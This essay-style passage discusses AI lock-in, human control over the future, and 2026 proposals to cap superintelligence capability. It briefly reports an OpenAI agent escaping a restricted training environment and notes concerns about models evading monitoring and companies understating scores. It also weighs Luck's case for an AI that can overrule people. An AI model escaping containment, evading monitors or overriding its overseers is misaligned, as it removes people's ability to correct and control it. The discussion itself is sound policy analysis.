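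The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even if a superintelligence cared about people, they would live like the pets of a kind owner. It could ask them what they wanted, but they would still lack the last check that citizens have on a government, which is the ability to overthrow it. The AI would have to be unable to act against people's interests, not just unwilling, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. He also thinks that making an AI's motives permanent could lock in a mistaken idea of what people's interests are.

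By this standard, Bostrom's guardian dominates everyone under it. Bostrom also allows for a singleton whose inhabitants really control its goals, and that kind might not dominate them. The guardian is also hard to notice, which makes it worse because people can't contest a power they don't know about. Better forecasting would make it even harder to notice, because a guardian that foresaw trouble early could step in rarely and gently.

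Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to want God not to exist, which many people would find hard to accept. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. He thinks the future would be better with an AI that could overrule people and stop the attacks than with one that could never act against their interests and so would not stop them. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible while leaving room for someone to stop us for the right reasons, and compares that power to the power parents have over children.

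This reply accepts that people would be less free and disputes only whether that would be bad. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. His example also assumes that the AI is right, but people under a real guardian could do nothing if they decided it was wrong. The comparison with parents is also weak because courts can overrule parents, and their power ends when the child grows up.

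### People designed to agree

MacAskill's designed citizens may never want anything the regime forbids, because their makers chose their preferences so that they would sincerely support it. They might count as free if freedom just means that nothing stops you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin objected that under this definition, a tyrant could free his subjects by making them want less.

Frankfurt held that people can be free however they came by their desires, as long as they truly identify with them. A story that Alfred Mele told in 2006 tests this view. A goddess in a deterministic world can foresee everything that will happen. She creates a fertilised egg and arranges its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do exactly what she wants thirty years later. Nobody interferes with Ernie after that, and he thinks about his decision as carefully as anyone would. Many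 people feel that he isn't free. But it is hard to say how he differs from anyone else in that world, since fixed causes led from their eggs to their actions too. Some compatibilists accept that Ernie is free.

If they are right, each of the designed citizens might choose freely too. They would still be unfree in Pettit's sense, because the regime could crush anyone who objected. Their approval would also be no evidence that the regime was good. If 99 percent of them would vote for a regime whether it was good or terrible, no one could learn from the vote which kind they had.

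Shaping people can't be the whole problem, because all parents shape their children. But parents have only rough control, and children meet people who disagree with their parents. A better test is whether people could come to reject the regime if they found good reasons to. The designed citizens would fail this test if their makers had succeeded. Today's chatbots are far from having that kind of control, since even months of secret persuasion hardly changed people's opinions.

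### Choices that change nothing important

Most people's individual choices already have almost no effect on the course of history. If a million other voters tossed coins to choose between two candidates, your vote would break a tie in about one election in 1,250, although the voters together would decide every election. A lock-in could take away this collective power without any one person noticing much difference.

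Humanity may never have had much power over the direction of civilisation. Assadi points out, for example, that nobody chose the spread of farming. People under Bostrom's guardian might have about as little say in that direction as a medieval peasant did, but far better lives. They would still have lost the chance to gain a say, and that loss falls outside Raz's test, which is about whether individuals can make something of their own lives.

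### Locking some things to keep others open

Some lock-in may be necessary for anyone to have choices later. A permanent ban on some weapon, for example, would remove one option but might preserve all the others. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If it stayed that high every century, humanity would have only a 16 percent chance of getting through the next ten centuries without such a catastrophe, compared with 99 percent if the risk were one in a thousand per century.

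Ord proposes that once humanity reaches safety, it should begin a long reflection on what kind of future is best. People could do other things during this time. Before taking any irreversible step, they would need to be confident enough about the broad direction, but they wouldn't need to settle every question in ethics.

A modest version of protective lock-in already exists. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, however many members of parliament vote for it. The AI systems that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could enforce something similar, protecting an institution from every change except those that result from voting and moral reflection. But in Germany, human judges with limited terms enforce the ban, and the German people could in principle adopt a new constitution. An AI-enforced version would need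 a similar way out to meet Pettit's standard.

The main objection is that whoever sets up the procedure has already chosen much of the result. Suppose humanity must decide whether to settle the galaxy quickly, slowly or not at all, and splits into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quickly | Slowly | Not at all |
| B | Slowly | Not at all | Quickly |
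| C | Not at all | Quickly | Slowly |

Two thirds of voters prefer "quickly" to "slowly", two thirds prefer "slowly" to "not at all", and two thirds prefer "not at all" to "quickly". If they vote on two of the options and then choose between the winner and the third, the third always wins. So whoever sets the order picks the result, even if everyone votes freely and honestly.

Deciding who may vote could matter even more. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that if digital minds had full political rights, their numbers would soon give them almost all the votes. Eight billion people would have 9 percent of the vote in a world with 80 billion digital minds. He adds that voting procedures are very hard to change because changing them shifts the balance of power, so an early choice could have lasting effects.

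Some procedures leave much more open than others, even though the objection is right that none is neutral. MacAskill argues that a slightly wrong way of reflecting on ethics may correct itself, whereas people with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. Refusing to set up any procedure wouldn't be neutral either, since it might leave the decision to whoever was strongest.

### What it would cost to keep options open

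MacAskill lists several ways to delay irreversible decisions, but warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful. One way is to put an expiry date on major laws and institutions, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed this to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no constitution should last longer without fresh consent. MacAskill suggests the period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, since a lot might happen in 20 years of very fast AI progress.

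His example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later.

Expiry dates can end good institutions as well as bad ones. An institution with a 90 percent chance of renewal every 20 years would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting 200 years. That might be acceptable for rules about AI rights, which MacAskill thinks nobody yet knows how to write, but not for a ban on doomsday weapons. Madison warned Jefferson that frequent expiry would weaken respect for government and unsettle property. A country that had outgrown its rivals by the renewal date could also demand much better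 terms, and a regime that had designed its own voters could expect to win any vote on renewal.

MacAskill would also restrict early claims to resources in space, because whoever takes them first may keep them for good. Governments could ban some claims or require international approval for them. The rules might take effect only once an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He suggests that new laws and treaties include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, while few people expect to need it.

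Waiting would put very few distant resources out of reach. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe shrinks what we could ever reach by less than a billionth each year. Nearby resources are a harder case, because a country that followed the rules while its rival broke them might fall permanently behind. Waiting would also postpone settlements that could survive a disaster on Earth.

Slowing AI would give people more time for all these decisions, but countries that agreed to slow down might cheat for fear that others would. One solution is for a single country or coalition to get far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. MacAskill warns that this could create the concentration of power that the delay is meant to prevent, so he would want the leader's power divided, for example among several democracies.

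AI companies have begun to make their own proposals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Sparrow's point that an AI's good intentions aren't enough.

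Altman and Brockman want the limits to apply to every leading developer so that cautious ones don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after one of its agents escaped from a restricted training environment, and it says the pause set it back against its competitors. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

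Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the limit a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair, because the limit has no number and no enforcer. However, the requirement to prove safeguards first would be a real constraint if someone enforced it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks the post is excellent but that refusing to hand the future to AI is not a plan on its own. He expects strong pressure to hand it over once superintelligence exists, because every known alternative will look worse in some way.

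The companies also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning.

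凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures from Kaplan's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability (137 against 149). A limit based on text prediction would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that a company could make its score look worse with almost no downside, and that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track finished models' abilities, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

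Even a perfect measure of the gap between AI and people would not rule out domination by other people, which doesn't require such a gap. A model well within a limit on that gap could still replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, so protecting choice would also require rules about whom these systems obey.
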